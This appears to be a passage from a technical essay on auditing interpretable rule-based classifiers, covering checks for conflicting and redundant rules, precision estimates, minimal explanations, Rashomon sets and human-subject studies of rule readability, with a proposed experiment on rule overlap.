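In the fourth step, the solver searches for a possible input that matches no rule. Anyone with no salary and a size of 120 or less matches none, so this decision set uses its default. If every possible input matched a rule in a DNF rule set, the rules would flag everybody, which is almost certainly a mistake.

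It makes sense to deal with conflicts first, because shortening rules can change the predictions when rules conflict. For a blue case with a salary, size 140 and weight 82, R2 and R4 originally fire, and a majority vote is tied. After we delete "size not 140" from R1, R1 fires too, and class 1 wins two to one. We also have to make deletions one at a time and check again after each. If two rules are identical, each makes the other redundant, but deleting both would leave their cases uncovered.

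The disjoint version of the loan rules, L∧D and ¬L∧D∧N, fails the third step because ¬L is globally redundant. Deleting ¬L makes the rules overlap again. No rule set that makes these predictions can avoid both overlap and redundant conditions, so the lender has to choose which matters more.

The results depend on the background constraints. Siala and colleagues generate these automatically from each feature's thresholds and values, so the constraints don't rule out, for example, an unemployed person with a salary above $50,000. As with thresholds, a missing constraint can create false conflicts and hide redundant conditions. A false constraint is more dangerous because it can hide real conflicts.

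*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) uses data instead of logic to find redundant rules. It treats one rule as included in another if the second covers every training case that the first does. This can pick up relations that nobody wrote down as constraints. But if every past applicant with a mortgage and a late payment also had a large debt, the method could delete a rule for mortgages and late payments because L∧D covers the same past applicants. L∧D would then miss future applicants who have a mortgage and a late payment but no large debt.

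### Each rule on new data

The artificial example has no data, so we return to the loans for the fifth step. The 90% precision of L∧D probably overestimates its precision on new applicants, because a learner picks rules partly for their precision on the training data.

The effect is largest for rules that cover few cases. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 candidate rules that each cover ten people, and each rule is no better than a coin toss. If the rules' results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one classifies all ten of its people correctly.

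*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) measures the gap between the precision printed next to a rule and the rule's precision on held-out data. It studies RuleCOSI+, which condenses an ensemble of trees into a short list of rules and prints each rule's training precision. When a rule has few cases, Obregon's replacement relies more on the ensemble's class probabilities for them. As the number of cases grows, it relies more on an estimate that combines the evidence from each of the rule's conditions. On 23 datasets, it reduced log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, by a median of 72% for random forests and 62.5% for boosted trees. It also produced almost 40% fewer rules, with no detectable difference in classification performance (F1). Two rule lists can therefore classify about equally well even if the percentages in one are much less reliable.

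The m-estimate is a simple correction that adds m imaginary cases, split between the classes in their overall proportions. With m = 5 and the 40% default rate in the loans, a rule that is right in five out of five cases gets (5 + 2)/(5 + 5) = 70% instead of 100%. The rule L∧D falls only from 90% to 85%.

Held-out data are even better. *Rule by Rule* (2024) measures each rule's precision on a separate validation set. Since it then uses those measurements to refine the rules, a fair final estimate would need a third dataset.

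Suppose the lender checks 100 new applicants, and L∧D covers 25 of them, of whom 21 default, for a precision of 84%. A rule with a true precision of 90% would get 84% or lower on 25 applicants about 24% of the time, so the lender has no strong reason to worry. Estimating a precision near 90% to within five points takes about 140 new applicants who match the rule. Since L∧D covers a quarter of applicants, the lender would need about 550 in total.

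It helps to print the counts as well as the percentage. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) warns that people pay too little attention to the quality of evidence, which makes rules with high precision but few cases especially misleading.

For a DNF rule set, the lender should also check the cases that only one rule covers. D∧N is right for 85% of all the applicants it covers and for 80% of the 20 whom L∧D does not cover. If the second figure fell below 50% on enough new data, deleting the rule would reduce errors, even if its overall precision were still high. The lender should check, too, whether the default rate among unflagged applicants stays near the 15% in the training data.

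### When a firing rule is a complete reason

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It is minimal if dropping any one of the values would remove the guarantee. Siala and colleagues connect both ideas to the audit.

According to their first result, the features of a firing rule are a sufficient reason for the prediction if the rule can't conflict with any other, because every input with the same values for those features also fires it. R3 meets this condition, but R2 doesn't because R4 can fire at the same time and the tie-break may favour R4.

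The second result is that if no rules conflict and no condition is redundant, the reason is also minimal. If we could drop a condition and still guarantee the prediction, other rules would already assign that class to every case the shorter rule adds, so the condition would be redundant, contrary to the assumption.

This proof works only if the default predicts a different class, an assumption that Siala and colleagues don't state. R3 shows why. If someone weighs more than 90 and has no salary, no rule fires. With a default of class 1, everyone who weighs more than 90 would be in class 1, so the salary condition would be unnecessary. But the redundancy test would not flag that condition, because it checks only what the rules cover. A DNF rule set avoids this problem because its default is always the negative class.

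Both results also assume that every condition fixes a feature to one value, such as "colour is blue". Binary features such as "debt above $1,000" satisfy this, because their only values are yes and no. All claims about "every possible input" again depend on the background constraints. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds that using constraints can remove redundant parts of explanations but may make the explanations harder to compute.

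A minimal reason need not be the only one, or the shortest. Suppose the lender's rules were L∧D and ¬L∧N, which never overlap and have no redundant conditions. An applicant with all three features matches L∧D, which is a minimal reason. D∧N is another, although it isn't a printed rule, because a person with a large debt and a new account matches one of the rules whatever their payment history. If this applicant followed the printed rule and cleared up the late payment, they would still be flagged.

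### Explaining a negative prediction

In a DNF rule set, one firing rule is enough to explain a positive prediction, but explaining a negative one takes a failed condition from every rule. For an applicant with no late payment, no large debt and no new account, the failed conditions are {L, D} for the first loan rule and {D, N} for the second. An explanation must include at least one condition from each set, which makes it a hitting set. Two hitting sets are minimal, meaning that no condition can be removed from them: "no large debt" alone, and "no late payment and no new account". The shortest explanation, here "no large debt", is always a minimum hitting set if no background constraints link the features.

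With such constraints, it can be even shorter. If one rule requires a debt above $1,000 and another a debt above $1,400, a debt of $800 fails both, even though the two conditions are different binary features.

Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difference. A rule set for wins by X has one rule for each of the eight winning lines, so three squares explain any win. Explaining a draw on a full board takes all four of O's squares, because three squares can block all eight lines only if they form a diagonal, and then O would have won.

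Finding a minimum hitting set is equivalent to the fire-station problem, so it is NP-hard, but a solver should handle ten or twenty short rules easily. In the worst case, many other questions about rule sets are also hard. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compared model types on nine kinds of question about explaining and verifying predictions. All nine have efficient algorithms for decision trees, and none is tractable for DNF formulas. The audit does part of this work in advance, because once a DNF rule set has no redundant conditions, a person can read a minimal reason for any positive prediction directly from the rules.

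The difference between the classes is reversed for someone who wants to change a prediction. An unflagged applicant becomes flagged by meeting all the conditions of any one rule, while a flagged applicant has to fail at least one condition of every rule that fires. In general, the minimal reasons for a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of the changes that would alter it, and vice versa, as *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) uses this connection to study decision trees and proves that any collection of minimal hitting sets can arise as the reasons for some tree's prediction.

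*Interpretable DNFs* proves that if every prediction, positive or negative, has an explanation that uses at most k features, then the classifier can be written with at most kᵏ rules of at most k conditions each. That is four rules for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3, however many features the data have. Conversely, any set of at most k rules with at most k conditions each gives such explanations, since one failed condition from each rule is enough to explain a negative prediction.

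The same work compares a family of learned rule sets with this property to decision trees of depth k on 11 datasets. Accuracy was broadly similar, and the rule sets usually had fewer than half as many rules as the trees had leaves. But the trees were clearly more accurate on some datasets. On tic-tac-toe with k = 6, the tree reached 92% accuracy and the rule sets 78% to 79%, depending on which class the rules described.

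### What Siala and colleagues found in existing learners

Siala and colleagues ran their tests on models from four software packages, with a limit of one hour per model. Orange learns decision sets and Boomer learns boosted rules. The other two learn decision trees, and each path in a tree counts as a rule.

| Learner | Models | Timed out | Average rules | Pairs that can conflict | Models with a redundant rule | Models with a globally redundant condition |
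|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 127 | 12 | 175 | 50% | 16 | 13 |
| Boomer | 180 | 16 | 97 | 99% | 42 | 20 |
| scikit-learn classification trees | 196 | 21 | 35 | none | 0 | 175 |
| Interpretable AI classification trees | 177 | 0 | 17 | none | 0 | 135 |

The conflict figures are averages over pairs of rules with different classes. They exclude models that timed out, which may well have been among the largest.

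Unlike the rules from the rule learners, a tree's paths never conflict, but they can contain redundant conditions. Every scikit-learn tree whose check finished had globally redundant conditions, which on average made up a third of its conditions. Interpretable AI's software optimises each tree as a whole instead of growing it greedily. Of its 177 trees, 42 had no globally redundant conditions, and in the other 135 an average of 10% of the conditions were globally redundant. Someone who chooses a tree to avoid conflicts should still check its paths for redundant conditions before using them as explanations.

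Boomer's rules conflict by design, because boosting gains accuracy by adding up many weak rules that may point in different directions. Siala and colleagues accept this, but object that finding a sufficient reason then becomes computationally hard. A conflict is not a defect in a weighted vote, but it does mean that one firing rule may not explain the outcome. A better test for such a model would be whether the other rules can outvote a given rule. (Boomer's average test accuracy was 95% and Orange's 71%, but they used different datasets, so this says little about the benefit of boosting.)

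Siala and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that explains a black-box model's prediction with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for it. They generated anchors for four types of model on three datasets. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of anchors with different predictions could conflict, meaning that some input matches both rules and at least one of them must be wrong about it. Such conflicts were much less common than in Orange's decision sets, but the anchors were also much longer, with up to 17 conditions.

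### Many rule sets fit almost equally well

Many different rule sets can pass all five checks. *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models* (Hara and Ishihata, 2018) lists the best rule sets for recognising poisonous mushrooms, using up to four rules from 69 candidates. Four rule sets covered every poisonous mushroom and so had a perfect score, and an algorithm that returns only one optimum would have left out the other three. The score doesn't penalise covering edible mushrooms by mistake, although every candidate rule was right at least 90% of the time.

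The Rashomon set is the set of all models with near-optimal scores. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) presents ways to list, count or sample its members. There, a rule set's score is its error rate plus λ for each rule, and the Rashomon set contains every selection from a list of candidate rules that scores at most θ.

The exact method builds rule sets one rule at a time. Adding a rule never removes a false alarm and always adds another λ to the penalty. If the false alarms and the penalty together exceed θ, the method can skip every larger set that begins with the same rules. With 30 candidates, it found 21 rule sets for the recidivism dataset compas, 15 for mushrooms, 364 for congressional voting records and 2,807 for credit scoring, each in under a tenth of a second.

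With more candidates or a higher θ, the collection can grow to around 100 million rule sets. One of the approximate methods handles this by adding random constraints, such as requiring an even number of rules from a random part of the list. Each constraint keeps about half of the rule sets. After ten constraints, the method can count the remaining rule sets and multiply by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to estimate the total. It repeats this several times and takes the median.

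On compas, Ciaperoni and colleagues measured how much the rule sets in a collection of 2,003 relied on each feature, and compared fairness towards men and women in a second collection of 1,409. Samples of 400 rule sets gave good estimates of the range of reliance on each feature, and a 10% sample gave accurate estimates of most of the fairness statistics. They also show two rule sets with similar accuracy that differ greatly in how often they flag people of different races, so a court that looked at only one would not know about the alternative.

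These counts depend heavily on what "near-optimal" means. Ciaperoni and colleagues call the accuracies in one compas collection similar, though they ranged from 56% to 65% and predicting that nobody reoffends would be right for 55% of the people in the data. For the voting records, they set λ to 0.1 and θ, the highest score allowed, to 0.8. Lower scores are better, and an empty rule set scores about 0.39, so the 364 rule sets can include some that are much worse than having no rules. A lender who wants to know about real alternatives should use a much tighter limit, such as one percentage point above the best score.

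Even then, a different rule set with a similar number of errors can lead to a different conclusion. In the loan example, adding L∧N to the two rules flags anyone with at least two of the three warning signs and raises the number of errors from 28 to 30. A reader of the original set would conclude that only people with a large debt are risky, while a reader of the larger set would conclude that a late payment and a new account are enough. The two sets differ on only ten applicants, four of whom defaulted. If the true default rate in that group were 60%, a sample of ten would still contain four or fewer defaulters about 17% of the time.

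So the lender can use the two-rule set to make predictions, but shouldn't conclude that a large debt is necessary for a high risk. The precision of each rule is more reliable. If about 90% of new applicants with a late payment and a large debt go on to default, that is true whatever other rule sets exist. The absence of a rule or feature is much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, since the learner may have left it out to make the rule set slightly simpler, or because another feature carried nearly the same information.

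Listing every good alternative is still difficult for rule sets. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that exact methods for rule-based models scale poorly as the number of candidate rules, the size limit or the tolerance grows. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) approximates the collection of near-optimal decision trees and describes a variant guaranteed to include every near-optimal rule list up to a given depth. The paper doesn't cover unordered rule sets.

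An option that takes less computation is to retrain the learner on random resamples of the data and count how often each rule and feature reappears. This is easy to do with any learner, but it finds only some of the alternatives. A rule that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident of the sample, but it can still be misleading about the world. The asthma rule, for example, would probably have reappeared every time.

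## What experiments with people show

A rule set can pass every check described so far and still confuse the people who use it. Detecting this confusion requires experiments with readers. Few such experiments exist, and some of their apparent disagreements arise because they measure different things.

### Understanding, plausibility and trust

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model that always predicts the majority class is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would find it plausible.

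Warranted trust means relying on a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) warns that it may be possible to manipulate people's trust without changing a model's accuracy. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, who found that overly detailed explanations from clinical software made people trust it more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust.

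The asthma rule is very easy to apply, so people would do well in a test of whether they understood it. Doctors found it implausible, and they were right not to trust it. Someone with no medical training might have accepted it as readily as any other rule.

### A decision set against a decision list

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their decision sets on 47 Stanford students in a data mining course. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records, and answered 12 questions. Ten were true/false questions about partly described patients. For example, students had to judge whether a smoker with a respiratory illness was certain to have lung cancer. The correct answer was no, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50. For the other two questions, students wrote a description of the patients with a particular disease, which two graders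 marked as right or wrong.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True/false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true/false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The difference in correct descriptions is very large. Students who read the list often forgot that a line applies only if all the earlier ones failed. Those who read the decision set made simpler mistakes, such as leaving out a condition or describing only one of several rules for a disease. Readers of a DNF rule set can make the same mistake of describing only one rule. A reader who stopped after L∧D would wrongly tell people with a large debt, a new account and no late payment that they are safe.

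The times for descriptions are less reliable than they look. The analysis leaves out about ten of the 94 descriptions because the graders disagreed on them. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 397-second figure is based on only about seven correct answers.

The study also can't show that low overlap helps, because it didn't vary overlap. The decision set did better than the list even though it had more overlap, 0.09 compared with zero by Lakkaraju and colleagues' measure.

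The two models also differed in coverage and length. The list had no rule for two of the six diseases, both rare blood cancers. The decision set had 12 rules with an average of 3.17 conditions, or 38 in total. The list had 11 rules with an average length of 8.46, but each rule's length includes the conditions in all earlier rules. If each line added a similar number of conditions, the printed list had only about 15. Students misread the list more often even though it was probably much shorter.

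The grading may have favoured the decision set. A correct description had to explain every rule for the disease and respect the "else" structure, so readers of the list had to include the exceptions that earlier lines create. A decision set has exceptions too, because a tie-break picks the disease when rules for different diseases both apply, but the grading guidelines don't mention them. A DNF rule set has no such exceptions, so the 81% may be a fairer estimate for DNF rule sets than for the decision sets in the study.

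A later experiment found a smaller gap. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) used rules to describe how a neural network diagnoses depression. They showed each of 33 people one of three formats and asked them five questions. Accuracy was 89.2% with a decision set and 83.7% with a decision list. With about 11 people per format, the standard error of that difference is at least six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers of the decision set took 231 seconds per question, compared with 369 for readers of the decision list.

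The third format first divides patients into groups and then gives the rules for each group. It did best, with 94.5% accuracy and 160 seconds per question. Another 11 people saw versions organised around the features that each question mentioned, and they answered faster, in 78 seconds. Software that displays a rule set could similarly let readers filter the rules by feature.

### What slows readers down

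Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, each varying one of three kinds of complexity in one of two settings. They wrote decision sets by hand about which foods aliens like or which drugs treat the aliens' symptoms, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each line gives a condition and the groups of foods or drugs that suit it.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 367. Nearly all the others had failed two rounds of practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic, and a lender's customers might well do worse.

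Participants had to name a suitable food or drug, check a recommendation, and say whether changing one feature would change the answer to that check. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to correct answers.

| Change to the decision set | Medical setting | Food setting |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in a line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
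| Embedding the concepts instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | +1.9 | +0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules can use. For example, a lender could define "warning sign" as a late payment or a new account, and then write the rule "large debt and warning sign". The lender could also embed the conditions in the rule itself, as "large debt and (late payment or new account)". Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster with embedded conditions, perhaps because they did not have to look up a definition elsewhere on the page.

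Intermediate concepts have statistically significant effects in both settings, after correction for the number of tests. Extra lines and extra output items have significant effects only in the medical setting. (The paper's text has the food setting instead, but the p-values in its results table show that it is the medical one.) Repetition has no significant effect on time in either setting.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for questions about a change than for predictions, and correct answers took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Someone who can work out a rule set's prediction may therefore still be wrong about how to change that prediction, which is what a rejected applicant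 most wants to know.

### Repeated terms are not the same as overlap

Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about overlap and more about length and new concepts. They reason that making rules disjoint is equivalent to limiting repeated terms, which had little effect.

The loan rules show that this equivalence is wrong. L∧D and D∧N overlap but repeat only the feature D, while the disjoint version, L∧D and ¬L∧D∧N, repeats both D and L. More generally, disjoint rules must always share a feature or use two linked ones.

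Taken literally, the results would therefore be a weak argument against disjoint rules, because making rules disjoint adds repetition, but they are no evidence that overlap is harmless.

The estimates for repetition are also imprecise. Their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to +5 seconds in the medical setting and −1.5 to +3 seconds in the food setting. One more repetition may well add as much time as one more line. The effect of lines is easier to detect because the number of lines ranged from two to ten, while repetitions ranged only from two to five.

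*Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) comes closer to a direct test by comparing several ways to write the same logical condition, including ordinary DNF and orthogonal DNF (another name for a disjoint rule set). Participants read a description of when a simulated agent takes an action, such as merging left on a motorway, and judged whether it would do so in a given situation. They answered 60 questions about driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. Some agents were designed to behave badly, so participants had to read the rules instead of guessing what a sensible agent would do.

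The setting, the size of the formula and negated groups (such as "not both of") significantly affected how well people understood the descriptions. Logical properties, including disjointness, had only "sparse effects", and DNF was not significantly easier to read than the other forms. The researchers dropped two forms after pilot studies because people were unwilling to read such long formulas. One of these is an extreme kind of disjoint rule set, in which every rule mentions every feature. The loan example would need only three such rules, but a rule set with ten features could need hundreds.

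This is decent evidence that disjointness makes little difference when people only have to predict an output. We expect the smallest effect on that task, because once one rule fires, a second doesn't change the prediction. The study didn't have people predict what would happen if a feature changed or somebody deleted a rule, and those answers depend on whether a second rule fires.

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed 215 people pictures of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes/no features. Participants saw which ones belonged to a species, then classified them from memory. Across 41 logical types of category, performance fell as the shortest formula for the category became longer. Categories were also easier to learn when they had fewer members than non-members. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in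 performance.

The overlapping and disjoint versions of the loan rules make the same predictions, so they have the same shortest formula, D∧(L∨N), which has three conditions. By Feldman's measure, the category is therefore equally hard to learn in both cases. But his participants learned from examples and never saw any rules, so his result doesn't show which version is easier to read. It is a reason to try the sentence "a large debt, plus a late payment or a new account", which is shorter than either rule set.

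### Longer rules can be more convincing

Rule learners usually favor short rules, but readers may not. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by asking online workers which rule they found more plausible in each of 158 pairs. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered roughly the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classifies a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule requires broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

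Preferences were measured with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if people tend to prefer the longer rule. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People didn't significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

People prefer longer rules partly because some of them misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests will be one or the other. A reader who interprets "late payment and large debt" this way will think that L∧D covers 140 of the 200 applicants instead of 50. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions that people could answer correctly only if they understood that "and" requires both conditions. The share of workers who failed the screening quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for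 cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. Printing "all of the following" above a rule's conditions is an easy way to prevent this mistake.

A third experiment also showed people each rule's precision and the number of cases it covered. People preferred rules with higher precision (τ = 0.24) but ignored the number of cases. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). The second rule's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 66%, so the one-point difference is not evidence that it is the better rule. Printing the counts next to each rule is still useful, but readers may need help to interpret them.

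A preference for longer rules doesn't mean that a learner should add conditions to please its readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics in which participants could not reliably judge whether a rule was true, so the preferences show what people find persuasive. Added detail can make a claim seem more likely even when it makes the claim less likely. However, experts sometimes want longer rules too. In a 1993 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

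Experts also find rules more acceptable if each condition points in the expected direction, according to work from 2001 that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite. The disjoint loan rule ¬L∧D∧N violates this, because it seems to treat having no late payment as a reason to expect default. The condition ¬L is also redundant, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* warns that redundant conditions can lead readers to misinterpret a model. Making rules disjoint could therefore make them less plausible without changing any predictions.

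### How many rules people can handle

Kumar and colleagues describe rule sets with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules as "well within the range humans can inspect". As evidence, they cite interviews from 2023 about a planned assistance system for machine operators at a German manufacturer. The interviewees were a director, in a pilot interview, and four other staff.

The staff's answers depended on who would read the rules and why. Operators would look only at the rules that fire in their current situation, which should number at most about four. For a process engineer who studies the whole model, the limit was 15 to 20 rules. Data specialists regarded 30 to 100 rules as highly complex, and one of them said that many dissimilar rules would be more acceptable than rules that overlap a lot. These are opinions about a system that didn't exist yet, so they show what staff expected to manage. The planned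 rules were also meant to predict numbers instead of classes.

Other suggested limits are no better established. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) remarks that lists of more than about ten rules can become daunting, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. The experiments by Lage and colleagues stopped at ten lines, so they can't establish a limit either. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) reports that experts testing an interactive tool for exploring rules looked at no more than two features at once. This suggests that long rules are a problem as well as long lists, but it is still unclear whether many short rules are better than a few long ones.

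Ten rules is a reasonable working limit if people have to read the whole set. A larger set may be fine if they only need to read the rules that fire, but someone who wants to know why no rule fired still has to look at every rule.

### A test that varies only the overlap

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists overlap among the factors that may make rules harder to understand, and notes that nobody had fully investigated how these factors affect readers. That still seems true. A non-exhaustive search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied overlap while keeping the predictions the same, and none that asked people to find a faulty rule in a learned rule set.

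In a similar task, computer science students marked misleading concepts in image classifiers that base their predictions on named concepts (*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, 2025). *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) tested ten people on another, in which they judged whether generative AI workflows were faulty, then located each fault and chose a repair. They located 87.5% of the faults with automatic diagnostics and 35% without. They chose the right repair for only 62.5% with diagnostics and 30% without, so finding a fault and knowing how to fix it need separate scores.

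A lender or hospital could test overlap in a similar way by showing people the same predictions written as overlapping rules and as disjoint rules. The table shows what might go wrong with each version of the loan rules when an applicant has all three features.

| Task | Question | Risk with overlapping rules | Risk with disjoint rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Do the rules flag this applicant? | Very little | One more condition to read |
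| Change | Would they still do so without the late payment? | Stopping at L∧D and answering "no" | Missing that ¬L∧D∧N would now fire |
| Delete | Would they still do so if we deleted L∧D? | Missing that D∧N also fires | Very little |
| Find a fault | Is a rule wrong, and if so, which one? | Blaming the wrong one of several firing rules | Mistaking "no late payment" for an error |

The right answer to the deletion question is "yes" for the overlapping rules and "no" for the disjoint ones, so each version needs its own answer key. The other tasks show why it isn't obvious which version would do better. The test could run as follows:

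1. Choose eight rule sets of four to six rules, with features that the readers know. Add a bad rule to four of them, such as one that predicts default for people with high incomes and no debt.
2. Write an overlapping and a disjoint version of each set, and use a solver to confirm that both make the same predictions on every possible input.
3. Show each reader four sets in the overlapping version and the other four in the disjoint version. Swap the versions for half of the readers, and balance the bad rules between them. Shuffle the rules within each set, since people may give more weight to whichever comes first.
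4. For each set, ask three prediction questions, three change questions and one deletion question. Then ask whether any rule is wrong and, if so, which one.
5. Record accuracy and time to measure understanding, and ask how convincing the rules are to measure plausibility.
6. If the readers are experts, measure warranted trust as well. Show them the full files of past applicants, including some whom the rules got wrong, and let them accept or overrule each prediction. Compare how often they accept correct and incorrect predictions.

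Accuracy on the change questions is a good main measure because these questions are hard and matter to applicants. Each reader answers 12 of them per version. If about 80% of answers are correct, chance alone gives the difference between a reader's two scores a variance of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/12 ≈ 0.027. Readers will also differ in how much the version affects them. A standard deviation of ten percentage points for this adds 0.01, for a total of about 0.037. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, the test needs about

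n = 7.84 × 0.037/d²

readers. That is about 115 for a difference of five percentage points and 29 for ten points. A target of 120 leaves a small margin. If online recruits drop out at the same rate as in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, reaching 120 would take about 300 recruits.

With 120 readers, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. If that difference were close to zero, the lender could rule out an effect of five points, which is much more informative than a non-significant result alone. With only 12 colleagues, the interval would extend about 12 points either side, so the test could detect only a very large effect. Eight rule sets are also a small sample, and one odd set could produce the whole difference, so it is worth checking that most of them show a difference in the same direction.

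To find out why results differ between the versions, a researcher would also need to control for length, because the disjoint version usually has more conditions. A third version could keep the overlap and add redundant conditions, such as "debt above $450" in a rule that already requires "debt above $1,000". A lender who only wants to know which version to print doesn't need this control, since anyone using the disjoint rules has to read the extra conditions anyway.
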